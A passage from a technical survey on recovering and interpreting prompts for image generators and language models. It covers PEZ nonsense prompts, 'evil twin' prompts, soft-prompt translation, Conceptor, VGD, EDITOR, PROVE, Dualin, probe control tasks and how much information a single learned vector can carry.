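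The names are harder to judge. "Yokohama" could bring in a Japanese look that suits the pictures, or the optimizer could have picked it because it moved CLIP's vector slightly in the right direction for reasons unrelated to the city. The same doubt applies to emojis. Wen and colleagues say that an emoji in one landscape prompt stood for the trees at the side and the colour theme. They suggest that the optimizer chooses emojis because they fit useful information into few tokens. This is plausible, since people often add emojis that match the picture to their captions. However, their evidence is a comparison of the prompt with the picture, and a person who knows the picture can find a reason for almost any token.

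Some useful tokens describe where a thing usually appears rather than the thing itself. When Wen and colleagues searched for prompts that made a language model sort news articles by topic, some results included "BBC", and another was "Brian blog". Neither describes the task, but both indicate what sort of text the model is given. "Tutorials" may do the same for the style prompt, since online drawing lessons pair illustrations with captions containing that word.

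### Joining two prompts

Wen and colleagues also searched for a prompt for each of two unrelated pictures and then put one prompt after the other. One pair was painted horses on a beach and a realistic sunset in a forest. The pictures generated from the joined prompt combined elements of both.

A nonsense prompt kept at least some of its effect when more tokens were added, which suggests that, unlike a password, it does not work only as an indivisible whole. Daras and Dimakis saw something similar with birds and bugs, as did Millière when DALL-E 2 drew an "eidelucertlagarzard" eating a "maripofarterling".

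The plain words could be responsible for all of this. If one prompt includes "horses" and the other "sunset", joining just those two words might give the same pictures. A useful test would join only the plain words of the two prompts, and then only the remaining tokens. The examples also show that subjects combine, but not that the generator follows grammar. A joined PEZ prompt doesn't specify how the horses relate to the forest, and the generator puts them together in a plausible way. In the bird and bug sentence, the English word "eating" specifies the relation, but birds eating bugs is also the most likely picture of the two together. Swapping the two strings would be more informative, because a model that followed the grammar would draw bugs eating birds.

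### Testing what a token contributes

Several simple changes to a prompt can show what its parts do. Let S(P) be the average similarity between the target picture and the pictures that a generator makes from prompt P with many random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise). The contribution of token i is then the loss from leaving it out:

Δᵢ = S(P) − S(P without token i)

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
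|---|---|---|
| Delete one token | Similarity stays the same | The token is filler, or another token duplicates it |
| Replace a token with a related word, then with a random one | Only the random word lowers similarity | The token works through its meaning |
| Put the tokens in random order | Similarity falls | Neighbouring tokens work together, as the pieces of a word do |
| Change the seed | The subject changes | The prompt only narrows the range of subjects |
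| Change the model | Similarity falls | The effect depends on the first model's tokenizer or weights |
| Keep only the plain words | Similarity stays the same | The nonsense contributes little |

If a prompt contains both "campfire" and "bonfire", deleting either may change nothing because the other still produces the fire, so the deletion test also has to remove tokens in pairs. Deletion also moves every later token forward one position, which can itself affect the result. Replacing the token with a neutral one avoids the shift, but no token is guaranteed to be neutral.

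The other difficulty is random variation between pictures. Suppose similarity has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. With n pictures per prompt, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.05 · √(2/n), so detecting a contribution of 0.01 at two standard errors takes about 200 pictures per version of the prompt. An 8-token prompt has nine versions, counting the original, which makes 1,800 pictures. Using the same seeds for every version should reduce the number. Similarity should also be measured with a model that the search did not use, since otherwise a token that only exploits the search model would appear useful.

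Ordinary captions need the same tests. Deleting "a" from a sensible caption such as "a photo of a cat" would probably change very little, so filler in an optimized prompt is notable only if the prompt has more of it than a caption does.

### Evil twins in language models

Researchers have carried out most of these tests on language models, where a prompt's effect is easier to measure because the model assigns a probability to every possible output. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that make a model respond as it does to an ordinary prompt. They compared an ordinary prompt p* with a candidate p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

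D(p* ‖ p) = E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

where d is an output that the model produces from p*, and the average runs over many such outputs. The divergence is zero when the two prompts lead to exactly the same probabilities. The search minimizes an estimate of it from 100 outputs, choosing new tokens in much the same way as AutoPrompt.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4, which had to guess the original prompt from the same outputs, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. The garbled string imitated the prompt more closely, but it contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". The fluent sentence leaves out the request for two ways, which probably explains much of its higher divergence. "Két" could be a coincidence in a single example,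 but it is the kind of substitute that Millière built by hand.

The search's starting point also matters. Over 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess beat that guess 92% of the time, while searches that started from arbitrary tokens beat it only 54% of the time. Some of the readable words in the twins may therefore come from GPT-4.

Many twins also worked in other models. Melamed and colleagues gave other models 100 twins from Vicuna and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers fitted the original prompts. Gemini Pro's answers received the top rating for 75 of the twins, and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. The readable words in the twins surely help, since any capable model can respond to "aerate soil".

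To find out whether the strange tokens matter, Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a special "unknown" token. The replacements generally changed the model's response more in the twins than in the ordinary prompts, so the twins depended on nearly all their tokens. The researchers had expected the twins to contain a few important words and a lot of filler.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a more mixed conclusion. They found 208 10-token prompts that each made the language model Pythia-6.9B continue with a specific sentence, word for word. They then deleted tokens from each prompt as long as the model still produced the same sentence. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, so about a fifth of all the tokens were unnecessary. The search always fills ten positions, even when fewer would be enough.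 Digits, punctuation, bits of code and other non-linguistic tokens made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that remained.

Next, they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Half had 15 or fewer, and these substitutes were often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Rakotonirina and colleagues call these tokens fillers, meaning that the output depends on having some token in that position but depends little on which one.

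Some replacements changed the output in a sensible way. One nonsense prompt contained "Phoenix" and made the model write about the largest city in Arizona. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix", the model wrote about the largest city in Canada. The prompt apparently worked like a template with a slot for a city, although it had no recognizable grammar.

The order of the tokens still mattered. Rakotonirina and colleagues compared outputs using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling a prompt lowered the score to 0.03, or to 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. So these prompts are not simply lists of keywords. Shuffling also breaks up words that span several tokens, which may explain part of the drop.

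The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. A divergence reflects any shift in the probabilities, even one too small to change the sentence the model writes, while Rakotonirina and colleagues counted only changes to the sentence. The "unknown" token may also be an unusually disruptive substitute, even for a token that has many harmless ones.

Another experiment supports the lower estimate of filler. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used 20-token prompts to make LLaMA-2 and Vicuna write specific sentences. Removing or replacing one random token broke more than 70% of the prompts that had worked. If about a fifth of the tokens are unnecessary, as in Pythia, a random deletion should break roughly 80%. The prompts also contained indirect cues, as prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the sentences.

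Ordinary text also contains a lot of filler. Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the deletion procedure to the natural prompts, which averaged 39 tokens, and could remove 61% of the tokens without changing the output. That is a larger share than they could remove from the nonsense, although the natural prompts were about four times as long and so had more tokens to spare.

These results only partly carry over to image generators. In Pythia, the last token was almost impossible to replace because the model has to continue directly from it. A text-to-image model has no sentence to continue, and its denoiser can take information from every position, so a useful word should be able to appear almost anywhere. A picture can also partly resemble its target, whereas an exact sentence has to be reproduced in full. For both reasons, prompts for images should survive deletion and shuffling better than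 prompts for sentences do.

### Whether nonsense leads to unusual encoder outputs

A prompt that looks strange as text may still give the denoiser an ordinary input. If Daras and Dimakis are right about the bird string, the encoder's output for it is very similar to its output for "bird". A nonsense prompt may instead produce an encoder output far from that of any ordinary caption. In that case, a search over existing tokens would also reach new regions, but it would do so in the encoder's output, whereas textual inversion does so in the input embeddings.

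One could measure this by encoding a large collection of captions and computing, for each nonsense prompt P,

R(P) = (distance from P's output to the nearest caption's output) / (typical distance from one caption's output to the nearest other caption's)

A value near 1 would mean that the prompt is no more isolated than an ordinary caption. Random tokens and shuffled captions would show what values to expect from unoptimized nonsense. Both CLIP's single text vector and its full sequence of outputs need this comparison, because PEZ optimizes only the single vector, while the denoiser uses the sequence. PEZ prompts might score well above 1 on the single vector, since the PEZ loss rewards moving across the modality gap towards images.

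None of these studies reports such a measurement for CLIP or any other text-to-image encoder. It is therefore an open question whether nonsense prompts for image generators produce encoder outputs that ordinary captions do not.

The closest evidence comes from a language model, LLaMA2-7B. Cherepanova and Zou took the last layer's vector at the end of each prompt and projected these vectors into two dimensions with UMAP. Optimized prompts, natural prompts and random strings formed separate groups. So the model does not seem to convert optimized nonsense into the same internal state as normal text, even when both lead to the same sentence.

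The separation may partly reflect the wording of the natural prompts. These had the form "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target, and prompts that share an opening and a task are likely to cluster together. A wider range of natural prompts might have overlapped with the optimized ones. A two-dimensional map also distorts distances, so it can show that groups differ but not how far apart they are.

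## Putting learned inputs back into readable words

A learned vector has to be translated into words because it contains no readable tokens, whereas even a very strange hard prompt usually contains a few. The simplest method is to project the vector to its nearest token, but this would turn Trabucco and colleagues' vase vectors into "cat". With language models, projection can also fail for whole sentences.

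### Nearest tokens can spell any text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, deliberately searched for soft prompts with misleading translations. They used GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. For each task they picked 62 unrelated texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. The search started from the embeddings of one of these texts and minimized

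L = L_task + γ · ‖p − e‖² / n

where p is the soft prompt, e is the list of token embeddings for the unrelated text, n is the number of tokens, and γ is 0.01. The first term makes the prompt good at its task, and the second keeps it close to the text. To translate the result, Khashabi and colleagues replaced each vector with the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it. They then scored how well the words matched the unrelated text, with 100% for a complete match.

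| Task | Accuracy without the second term | Accuracy near an unrelated text | Match with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question calls for | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt that sorted news by topic translated exactly into an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, which rated films, translated into a line of code. Prompts held near a correct description of their task lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, the same as prompts held near unrelated texts.

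The translations occasionally contained a clue. In one prompt for rating films, "passive sheep" in the target sentence became "terrible sheep", and accuracy was 53.6%, against 51.2% for a prompt that matched the sentence exactly. A word that doesn't fit its sentence may therefore be worth examining, although this is only one example.

Very short texts were harder to imitate. The match fell below 60% for texts of four tokens, while the loss of accuracy stayed small for texts of seven or more. Imitation was easier in larger models, with the relative loss of accuracy falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to depth, because a deeper network can respond in more varied ways to changes in its input. But larger versions of GPT-2 also have more numbers per embedding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

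This happens because each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. Khashabi and colleagues prove this for any true distance. The dot product isn't a distance, but the result still holds for any token that projection can return, because a token that has the highest dot product with some vector also has the highest with every positive multiple of that vector.

These searches were designed to produce false translations, so they don't show how often an ordinary soft prompt has one, only that nobody can rely on the translation alone. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could use a soft prompt to rank job applicants unfairly and reassure its customers with a harmless translation.

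### Too many sums of words

A weighted sum of several words looks more promising, because a learned teapot could then be part "teapot", part "owl" and part "blue". The trouble, as with Trabucco and colleagues' vectors, is that such a sum almost certainly exists for any vector at all. To write a vector v as a weighted sum of Stable Diffusion 2.1's 49,408 token embeddings w₁, w₂ and so on, we solve

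a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₄₉₄₀₈w₄₉₄₀₈ = v

for the weights a. This amounts to 1,024 equations, one per entry, with 49,408 unknowns. If the token embeddings span the space, every v has a solution, and we can still choose 48,384 of the weights freely.

For example, a two-dimensional space could have three words with the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). The vector (2, 1) equals 2A + B, but it also equals A + C and 3A + 2B − C. Each sum breaks the vector into words differently, and we can't determine from the arithmetic which one reflects how the model uses the vector. A vector of random numbers can also be written as sums like these.

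Writing a learned vector as a weighted sum of token embeddings is informative only if the sum is restricted. Requiring non-negative weights may not be enough, because non-negative sums can still reach every vector if the token embeddings point in all directions around the origin. Limiting the number of words is more effective. Fifty words chosen in advance span only 50 of the 1,024 dimensions, so on average they account for about 5% of a random vector's squared length. Choosing the words to suit the vector raises this figure, so a good fit still needs to be compared with the fit for random vectors.

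### Conceptor

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, use a restricted sum to study concepts that Stable Diffusion 2.1 can already name. Their method, Conceptor, works as follows:

1. Generate 100 pictures from a prompt for the concept, such as "a president".
2. Keep the 5,000 tokens with the highest CLIP similarity to the average of these pictures.
3. Train a small network f that takes a token's embedding and outputs a non-negative weight for it.
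4. Add up all the weighted embeddings, put the sum into "a photo of a …" as a pseudo-word, and compute the usual denoising loss on the pictures.
5. Add a penalty when the 50 tokens with the largest weights do not account for the sum's direction.
6. After at most 500 training steps, keep only those 50 tokens.

The loss is

L = L_denoising + 0.001 · (1 − cos(w₅₀, w_all))

where w_all is the sum over all the tokens and w₅₀ is the sum over the top 50. Because f is a continuous function of the embedding, it gives similar weights to tokens with nearly identical embeddings. This restriction turned out to be very important. On a set of 28 professions, the CLIP similarity between Conceptor's pictures and the originals fell from 87.0 to 78.0 (on a scale of 100) when Chefer and colleagues learned the weights directly. It fell to 80.3 without the sparsity penalty, and to 82.9 with 10 words instead of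 50.

Many of the sums are easy to understand. The sum for "president" includes "Obama", "Trump" and "Biden", and the sum for "composer" includes "Beethoven" and "Mozart". Others reveal stereotypes, such as the sum for "secretary", which includes "clerk" but also "wife", "girl" and "ladies".

Chefer and colleagues can also shorten the list of words for a single picture. They delete one word at a time, generate the picture again from the same noise, and leave the word out if the new picture has a CLIP similarity above 95 to the original. For one picture of a snake, only "gecko" and "twisted" remained. In a picture of a construction crane, lowering the weight of "stork" changed the machine's shape, which suggests that both meanings of "crane" had affected it. For 67 of 100 pictures of a painter, the shortened list still included the name of a famous artist. The shortened lists may depend on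 the order of deletion, because when two words are interchangeable, either can be left out as long as the other remains.

Across 188 concepts, Conceptor's pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 86.2 to the originals, compared with 79.1 for PEZ prompts and 78.7 for captions from the model BLIP-2. The Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) was 9.8 for Conceptor, 18.2 for PEZ and 23.7 for the captions. Two sets of the model's own pictures of these concepts scored 7.1 against each other, so Conceptor comes fairly close to the best possible result. But it has an advantage over the other two methods because it can adjust fifty weights continuously and its output is a vector, which doesn't have to match any text a person could type.

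People also preferred Conceptor's words, choosing its list as the best description of the pictures in 70% of 160 responses covering eight concepts, compared with 26.9% for the BLIP-2 caption and 3.1% for the PEZ prompt. Participants judged only how well the words described the pictures, so these results don't show whether the words helped produce them.

### What Conceptor's words explain

Conceptor's restrictions do narrow the range of possible sums. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the procedure with new pictures and a new starting point for the network, about 80% of the ten most important words stayed the same for concrete concepts, and 72% for abstract ones. For all fifty words, the figures were 58% and 51%. But a different network or shortlist might produce other words just as consistently.

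It is less certain that the sum describes how the model represents the original word. Conceptor optimizes a vector to help denoise pictures of painters, not to match the embedding of "painter". In a test on new pictures, its vectors did this better than the concepts' own names, but a freely optimized vector did better still. Removing "Monet" from the sum shows what "Monet" contributes to Conceptor's vector. We can infer that the ordinary word "painter" draws on Monet in the same way, and the similarity between the two sets of pictures supports this inference.

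A word's contribution can also differ from its usual meaning. By itself, "link" makes Stable Diffusion draw a video-game character of that name, but in the sum for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides. A reader who doesn't change the weights and look at the pictures could easily misunderstand the list.

Conceptor's training pictures come from the model itself, so we can learn little from it about a new subject, such as a stranger's ceramic cat. It could be trained on photographs of the cat, but Trabucco and colleagues' results make it doubtful that a simple sum of words would capture a new subject.

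### What a fluency requirement changes

Other methods return an ordinary prompt and require it to be readable from the start. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, explain why earlier searches didn't produce such prompts by using Bayes' theorem:

P(I | T) = P(I) · P(T | I) / P(T)

Here P(I | T) is the probability that text T produces image I, P(T | I) is the probability that someone would describe I with T, and P(T) is the overall probability of T. For a fixed image, the best text maximizes P(T | I) / P(T). Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier searches favour improbable text because P(T) is in the denominator. This isn't quite right, since nonsense also has a low P(T | I), which can cancel the effect. A simpler explanation is that the objective doesn't reward readability and there are far more unreadable strings than readable ones.

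Their own method, VGD, maximizes

P(I | T) · P(T)^α

with α = 0.67. If α were 1, this product would equal P(I) · P(T | I), and the best text would be the most probable description of the image. If α were 0, the best text would be whatever made the image most probable, readable or not. Raising α therefore moves the search from the inputs a generator accepts towards the way a person would describe the picture.

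Suppose a nonsense prompt makes the image twice as probable as a plain sentence does, but is a million times less probable as text. When α, the weight on fluency, is 0, the nonsense prompt scores higher. The two tie at α = 0.05, and at 0.67 the sentence scores about 5,000 times higher. Even a small weight on fluency can favor the sentence, so a readable result doesn't show that the generator works better with readable prompts.

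To find a good text, VGD begins with the token that best matches the image in CLIP. A language model proposes ten next tokens for each of ten partial prompts, and the program keeps the ten best of the resulting hundred. It uses CLIP to estimate P(I | T), because generating a picture for every candidate would take too long. Kim and colleagues tested the two parts separately on AI-generated art from Lexica.art:

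| Version | CLIP similarity of the pictures | BERTScore against the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and language model | 0.735 | 0.801 |
| CLIP only | 0.768 | 0.751 |
| Language model only | 0.487 | 0.791 |

Making the text fluent lowers likeness by 0.033. The last row also shows a weakness of BERTScore, which is supposed to measure similarity in meaning. Choosing tokens without checking them against the picture lowered the score by only 0.010, so here it must mostly reflect whether the text resembles normal writing.

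In Kim and colleagues' results, PEZ scored higher for likeness on celebrity portraits (0.622) than the best version of VGD (0.546). This contradicts their claim that VGD gives the best likeness on all four of their datasets when a vision-language model proposes the words. A face is hard to describe in fluent English, so one would expect a fluency requirement to reduce likeness most on portraits.

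Readable prompts are easier to edit. In Kim and colleagues' examples, changing "winter" to "spring" in a VGD prompt changed the season in the picture. The same prompt let them ask for four wolves, which they couldn't get with PEZ or textual inversion. Editing a translation is a better test of it than judging whether it sounds plausible, because the edits show whether the words have the effects a reader would predict.

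### Decoding the encoder's output

EDITOR, the method of Li and colleagues, first searches for vectors that reproduce the target image, then translates them into words. A captioning model describes the image, and the generator's text encoder turns the caption into output vectors. The optimizer adjusts these vectors directly, rather than the token embeddings, until the generated picture is close to the target pixel by pixel. A decoder trained on pairs of texts and encoder outputs then writes a prompt. A second model encodes this prompt, compares the result with the optimized vectors, and revises the wording.

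The table gives results for 100 web images from LAION. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 200 means that, on average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely next tokens.

| Method | CLIP similarity | Visible difference (LPIPS, lower is better) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.756 | 0.455 | 8,040 |
| PH2P | 0.826 | 0.427 | 9,622 |
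| STEPS | 0.722 | 0.476 | 7,041 |
| VGD | 0.769 | 0.466 | 701 |
| PRISM | 0.817 | 0.426 | 173 |
| EDITOR | 0.826 | 0.401 | 187 |

EDITOR and PH2P have the same CLIP similarity, although PH2P's prompts have fifty times the perplexity. The strange tokens in PH2P's prompts are evidently not needed to reach that similarity, at least on these images.

Much of EDITOR's success comes from the caption. On a subset of Flickr photographs, its CLIP similarity was 0.784 when it started from the caption and 0.658 when it didn't, the latter being lower than PEZ's. Its prompts were still fairly readable without the caption, with a perplexity of 159, so the decoder seems to provide the fluency and the caption much of the content. The optimizer still adds something, because on the full set of Flickr images EDITOR scored 0.776, while the five captioning and vision-language models that Li and colleagues tested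 scored between 0.681 and 0.742.

Decoding to text loses some of what the optimizer finds. The decoded prompt's encoder output had an average cosine of 0.737 with the optimized vectors, an angle of about 43 degrees. Better decoding might reduce this gap, but some of what is lost may be impossible to put into words, because the optimizer isn't restricted to outputs that text can produce.

### Descriptions that don't depend on the generator

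ARPO, a method from 2025, improves a prompt by trial and error. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop that generates a picture from the current prompt, works out wording changes that should bring the picture closer to the target, and keeps the change with the highest CLIP similarity. The search uses feedback from the generator but takes place entirely in written language.

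Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *PROVE*, leave the generator out altogether. Their program asks a vision-language model for a caption and a list of visible objects, locates the objects with a detector, and has the model describe each one separately. It splits the descriptions into short claims, such as the colour of a coat, and checks each against the relevant part of the image. A claim c about an object with label ℓ survives if

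sim(x, ℓ with c) ≥ sim(x, ℓ) − δ

where x is the cropped image, sim is CLIP similarity and δ is a small allowance. Without the allowance the test would reject many true claims, because CLIP responds mostly to the object's name and extra detail tends to lower the score. CLIP is also poor at counting and spatial order, so the program takes numbers and positions from the detector's boxes.

Mallick and colleagues used two recent generators and measured likeness with DINO. "Plain description" means they simply asked a vision-language model to describe the image.

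| Method | COCO, FLUX.1 | COCO, SD 3.5 | Lexica, FLUX.1 | Lexica, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2P | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.137 | 0.101 |
| STEPS | 0.359 | 0.419 | 0.540 | 0.515 |
| VGD | 0.357 | 0.402 | 0.468 | 0.420 |
| Plain description | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.621 | 0.627 |
| PROVE | 0.660 | 0.615 | 0.741 | 0.611 |

The plain description beats all the searches in the table and is slightly ahead of PROVE in the last column. Recent generators can follow long, detailed English, so a good description may now be all a user needs. PH2P's near-zero scores are surprising after its good results elsewhere. Either its prompts don't work in these newer generators or the evaluations ran it differently.

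Mallick and colleagues also altered the target images, almost invisibly, to mislead CLIP's image encoder. On COCO with FLUX.1, PROVE's likeness score fell only from 0.660 to 0.654. This makes sense because most of the prompt comes from models that describe the image, and CLIP only filters their descriptions. For the same reason, PROVE's prompts are poor probes of token embedding space. They show that a generator can follow a good description, but the method doesn't search for inputs that a person would not write.

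### How much of the missing likeness is noise

Even a perfect prompt would not reproduce its target image exactly, because different starting noise leads to a different layout. Liu and colleagues therefore recover both a prompt and the noise. In their method, Dualin, a vision-language model describes the image and CLIP chooses style keywords. A language model merges the description and keywords into several candidate prompts, and CLIP picks the one closest to the image.

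To recover the noise, Dualin uses DDIM, a way of generating images that adds no further randomness after the start. The same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture, so the process can run approximately in reverse. At each step, the program computes

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

xₜ₊₁ = √ᾱₜ₊₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₊₁) · ε̂

where xₜ is the latent at noise level t, ε̂ is the denoiser's noise estimate with an empty prompt, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The first line estimates the clean latent, and the second moves it to the next higher noise level.

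Liu and colleagues then tested the prompt and the noise separately with Stable Diffusion 1.5. SSIM compares the local structure of two pictures and is higher when they are more alike.

| Input | CLIP similarity | LPIPS (lower is better) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and recovered noise | 0.928 | 0.371 | 0.643 |
| Prompt only | 0.807 | 0.452 | 0.334 |
| Recovered noise only | 0.739 | 0.263 | 0.680 |

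The paper's text gives a CLIP similarity of 0.263 for noise alone, but the table lists that number under LPIPS. With only the prompt, Dualin matches VGD, which scored 0.806 on DiffusionDB, apparently in the same test. Dualin's lead over VGD in similarity therefore comes almost entirely from the noise.

Recovering the noise closes 0.121 of the 0.193 gap between the prompt-only score and a perfect 1, or about 63%. That probably overstates how much of the gap comes from random sampling, because Dualin computes the noise from the target image, and the noise's 16,384 numbers can hold details that a better prompt would have included. The noise alone matches the target's layout and local appearance better than the noise and prompt together, as measured by both LPIPS and SSIM.

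A fairer estimate would come from comparing pictures that a generator makes from one prompt with different noise. Their average similarity is the most we should expect from a recovered prompt, even one identical to the original. Liu and colleagues generated their DiffusionDB targets from known prompts, so they could measure this. If the original prompts also scored about 0.81 with new noise, Dualin's prompts would be as good as the originals by this measure, and searching for better wording would gain little.

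## Telling a stored concept from an input the optimizer built

Even an accurate translation of a learned vector does not show where the vector's information came from. As with the stranger's ceramic cat, the model may already represent the subject, or it may represent only the parts, which the vector combines. The vector may instead be a perturbation, meaning that its numbers push the generator towards the right picture without using any representation that words also use.

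More than one explanation can apply to the same picture. Stable Diffusion could draw vases before Trabucco and colleagues found a vector near "cat" that produces them, so the model already had the category. But the vector looks more like a perturbation of "cat" than like another word for a vase.

The explanations make different predictions about four kinds of test:

| Test | Stored concept | Combination of parts | Perturbation |
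|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Pictures agree even on details missing from the photographs | Pictures agree on what the photographs show | Pictures agree on prompts like those used in the search, but may differ on others |
| New sentences | The vector works like a noun | It mostly works, though parts may come loose | It often fails |
| Other models | It works after translation if the other model has the concept | The category and some parts survive | It fails |
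| Unrelated targets | The search fails for things the model never stored | It succeeds for new arrangements of familiar parts | It succeeds for almost anything |

Details that the model draws correctly but the photographs don't show would be especially informative. Suppose the photographs show only the front of a mug with an unusual pattern on its back. If a learned vector repeatedly makes the model draw the correct pattern, the information must have come from the model. Drawing a handle would be much weaker evidence, because most mugs have one.

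The results from other models are harder to interpret. Trabucco and colleagues' vectors transferred poorly, but their map between models may have been the cause.

### Control tasks

Language model researchers have had a similar problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal vectors and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy may mean that the vectors encode parts of speech, or that the probe learned the task from its own training examples.

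Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. The network cannot have encoded these labels, so the probe has to memorize them. The comparison gives a measure called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

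They tested probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe's accuracy on real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe does nearly as well on labels with no pattern. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units hardly affects accuracy on the real task but makes it harder for the probe to memorize labels.

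The same idea applies to textual inversion. As a control, one would run the search with the same settings on image sets for which the model cannot have a concept. If these control searches worked as well as the ordinary ones, a successful search would give little evidence about what the model had stored. One could also reduce the number of steps, vectors or adjustable dimensions until the control searches failed but the ordinary ones still worked.

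But a control score can also depend on the trained network, not just the optimizer. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) replaced the classifier with a learned prefix, a set of continuous vectors optimized while GPT-2's weights stayed fixed. The prefix reached 94.28% on real parts of speech and 74.48% on random ones, so its selectivity was lower than that of either classifier they tested. With GPT-2's weights reset at random, it reached only 13.14% and 7.66%, barely above the scores for always guessing the most common label. The trained network had evidently helped the prefix learn even the random labels.

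A similar check for an image search would be to randomize the text encoder's weights, keep the trained denoiser, and repeat the search. If the search still worked equally well, the result would not require the encoder's learned representation of language. Randomizing the denoiser's weights would be pointless, because it could no longer generate images.

The choice of control also matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) favours using controls but argues that random labels make an unnatural task. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. Images of random static would be a poor control for textual inversion for a similar reason, since the search might fail only because the denoiser learned to produce natural pictures.

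### How much one vector can carry

Experiments with language models come close to such a control. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimized one input vector for each text so that a frozen model could reproduce the text from it. They counted a text length as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens. They also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

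| Text | Longest successful length | Average uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The model may have seen the books in training, but it had not seen the fan fiction and could not have stored the random sequences. The vectors still removed a similar amount of uncertainty in all three cases. A vector holds fewer tokens of random text only because each token is harder to predict and so uses more of the vector's capacity.

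A single learned vector can therefore supply much information that the model never stored. However, the random texts do not show whether the vector is a combination or a perturbation, because the model had already learned the individual words, and the vector may have specified only which ones to use and in what order. Image generators may also extract less from a vector, since the amount varied widely even among language models. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens of the books, while the somewhat larger Pythia-1.4B reproduced 160.

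A much smaller experiment shows what a search can do when nothing is stored. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin with a different bias, so the network had to estimate the bias from earlier flips. They then froze the network and optimized a soft prompt of six 128-number vectors for a new task. The prompt had 768 adjustable numbers, as many as a pseudo-word for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

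The soft prompt made a trained Transformer predict as well as possible for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Genewein and colleagues tried every sequence of six ordinary flips as a prompt, and none did this. They optimized the soft prompt on sequences of 50 flips, but it still worked well on sequences of 200.

They also tried an untrained Transformer with random weights. Soft prompts made it predict nearly as well as possible on two other coin tasks for up to 50 flips, but its performance fell quickly beyond that length. So an optimizer can build a working input for a network that has learned nothing, and in this case the input failed outside the conditions of the search. This supports testing pseudo-words in sentences unlike the training templates.

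The result is also hard to reconcile with a simple reading of *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which concludes from this research that a soft prompt can succeed at a new task only if the model's weights already contain the necessary circuits. Random weights apparently contained enough for coin flips. Li, Cotterell and Sachan's prefix failed on an untrained GPT-2, perhaps because choosing among dozens of parts of speech is harder, so random weights may suffice only for simple tasks.

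Searches can also fail in informative ways. Genewein and colleagues tried to adapt the trained network to a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%. The soft prompt improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, even with 25 vectors, while adjusting the weights did. The reason lies in how the network estimates the bias. If all biases are equally likely at first, then after h heads and k tails the probability of a bias b is proportional to

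bʰ (1 − b)ᵏ

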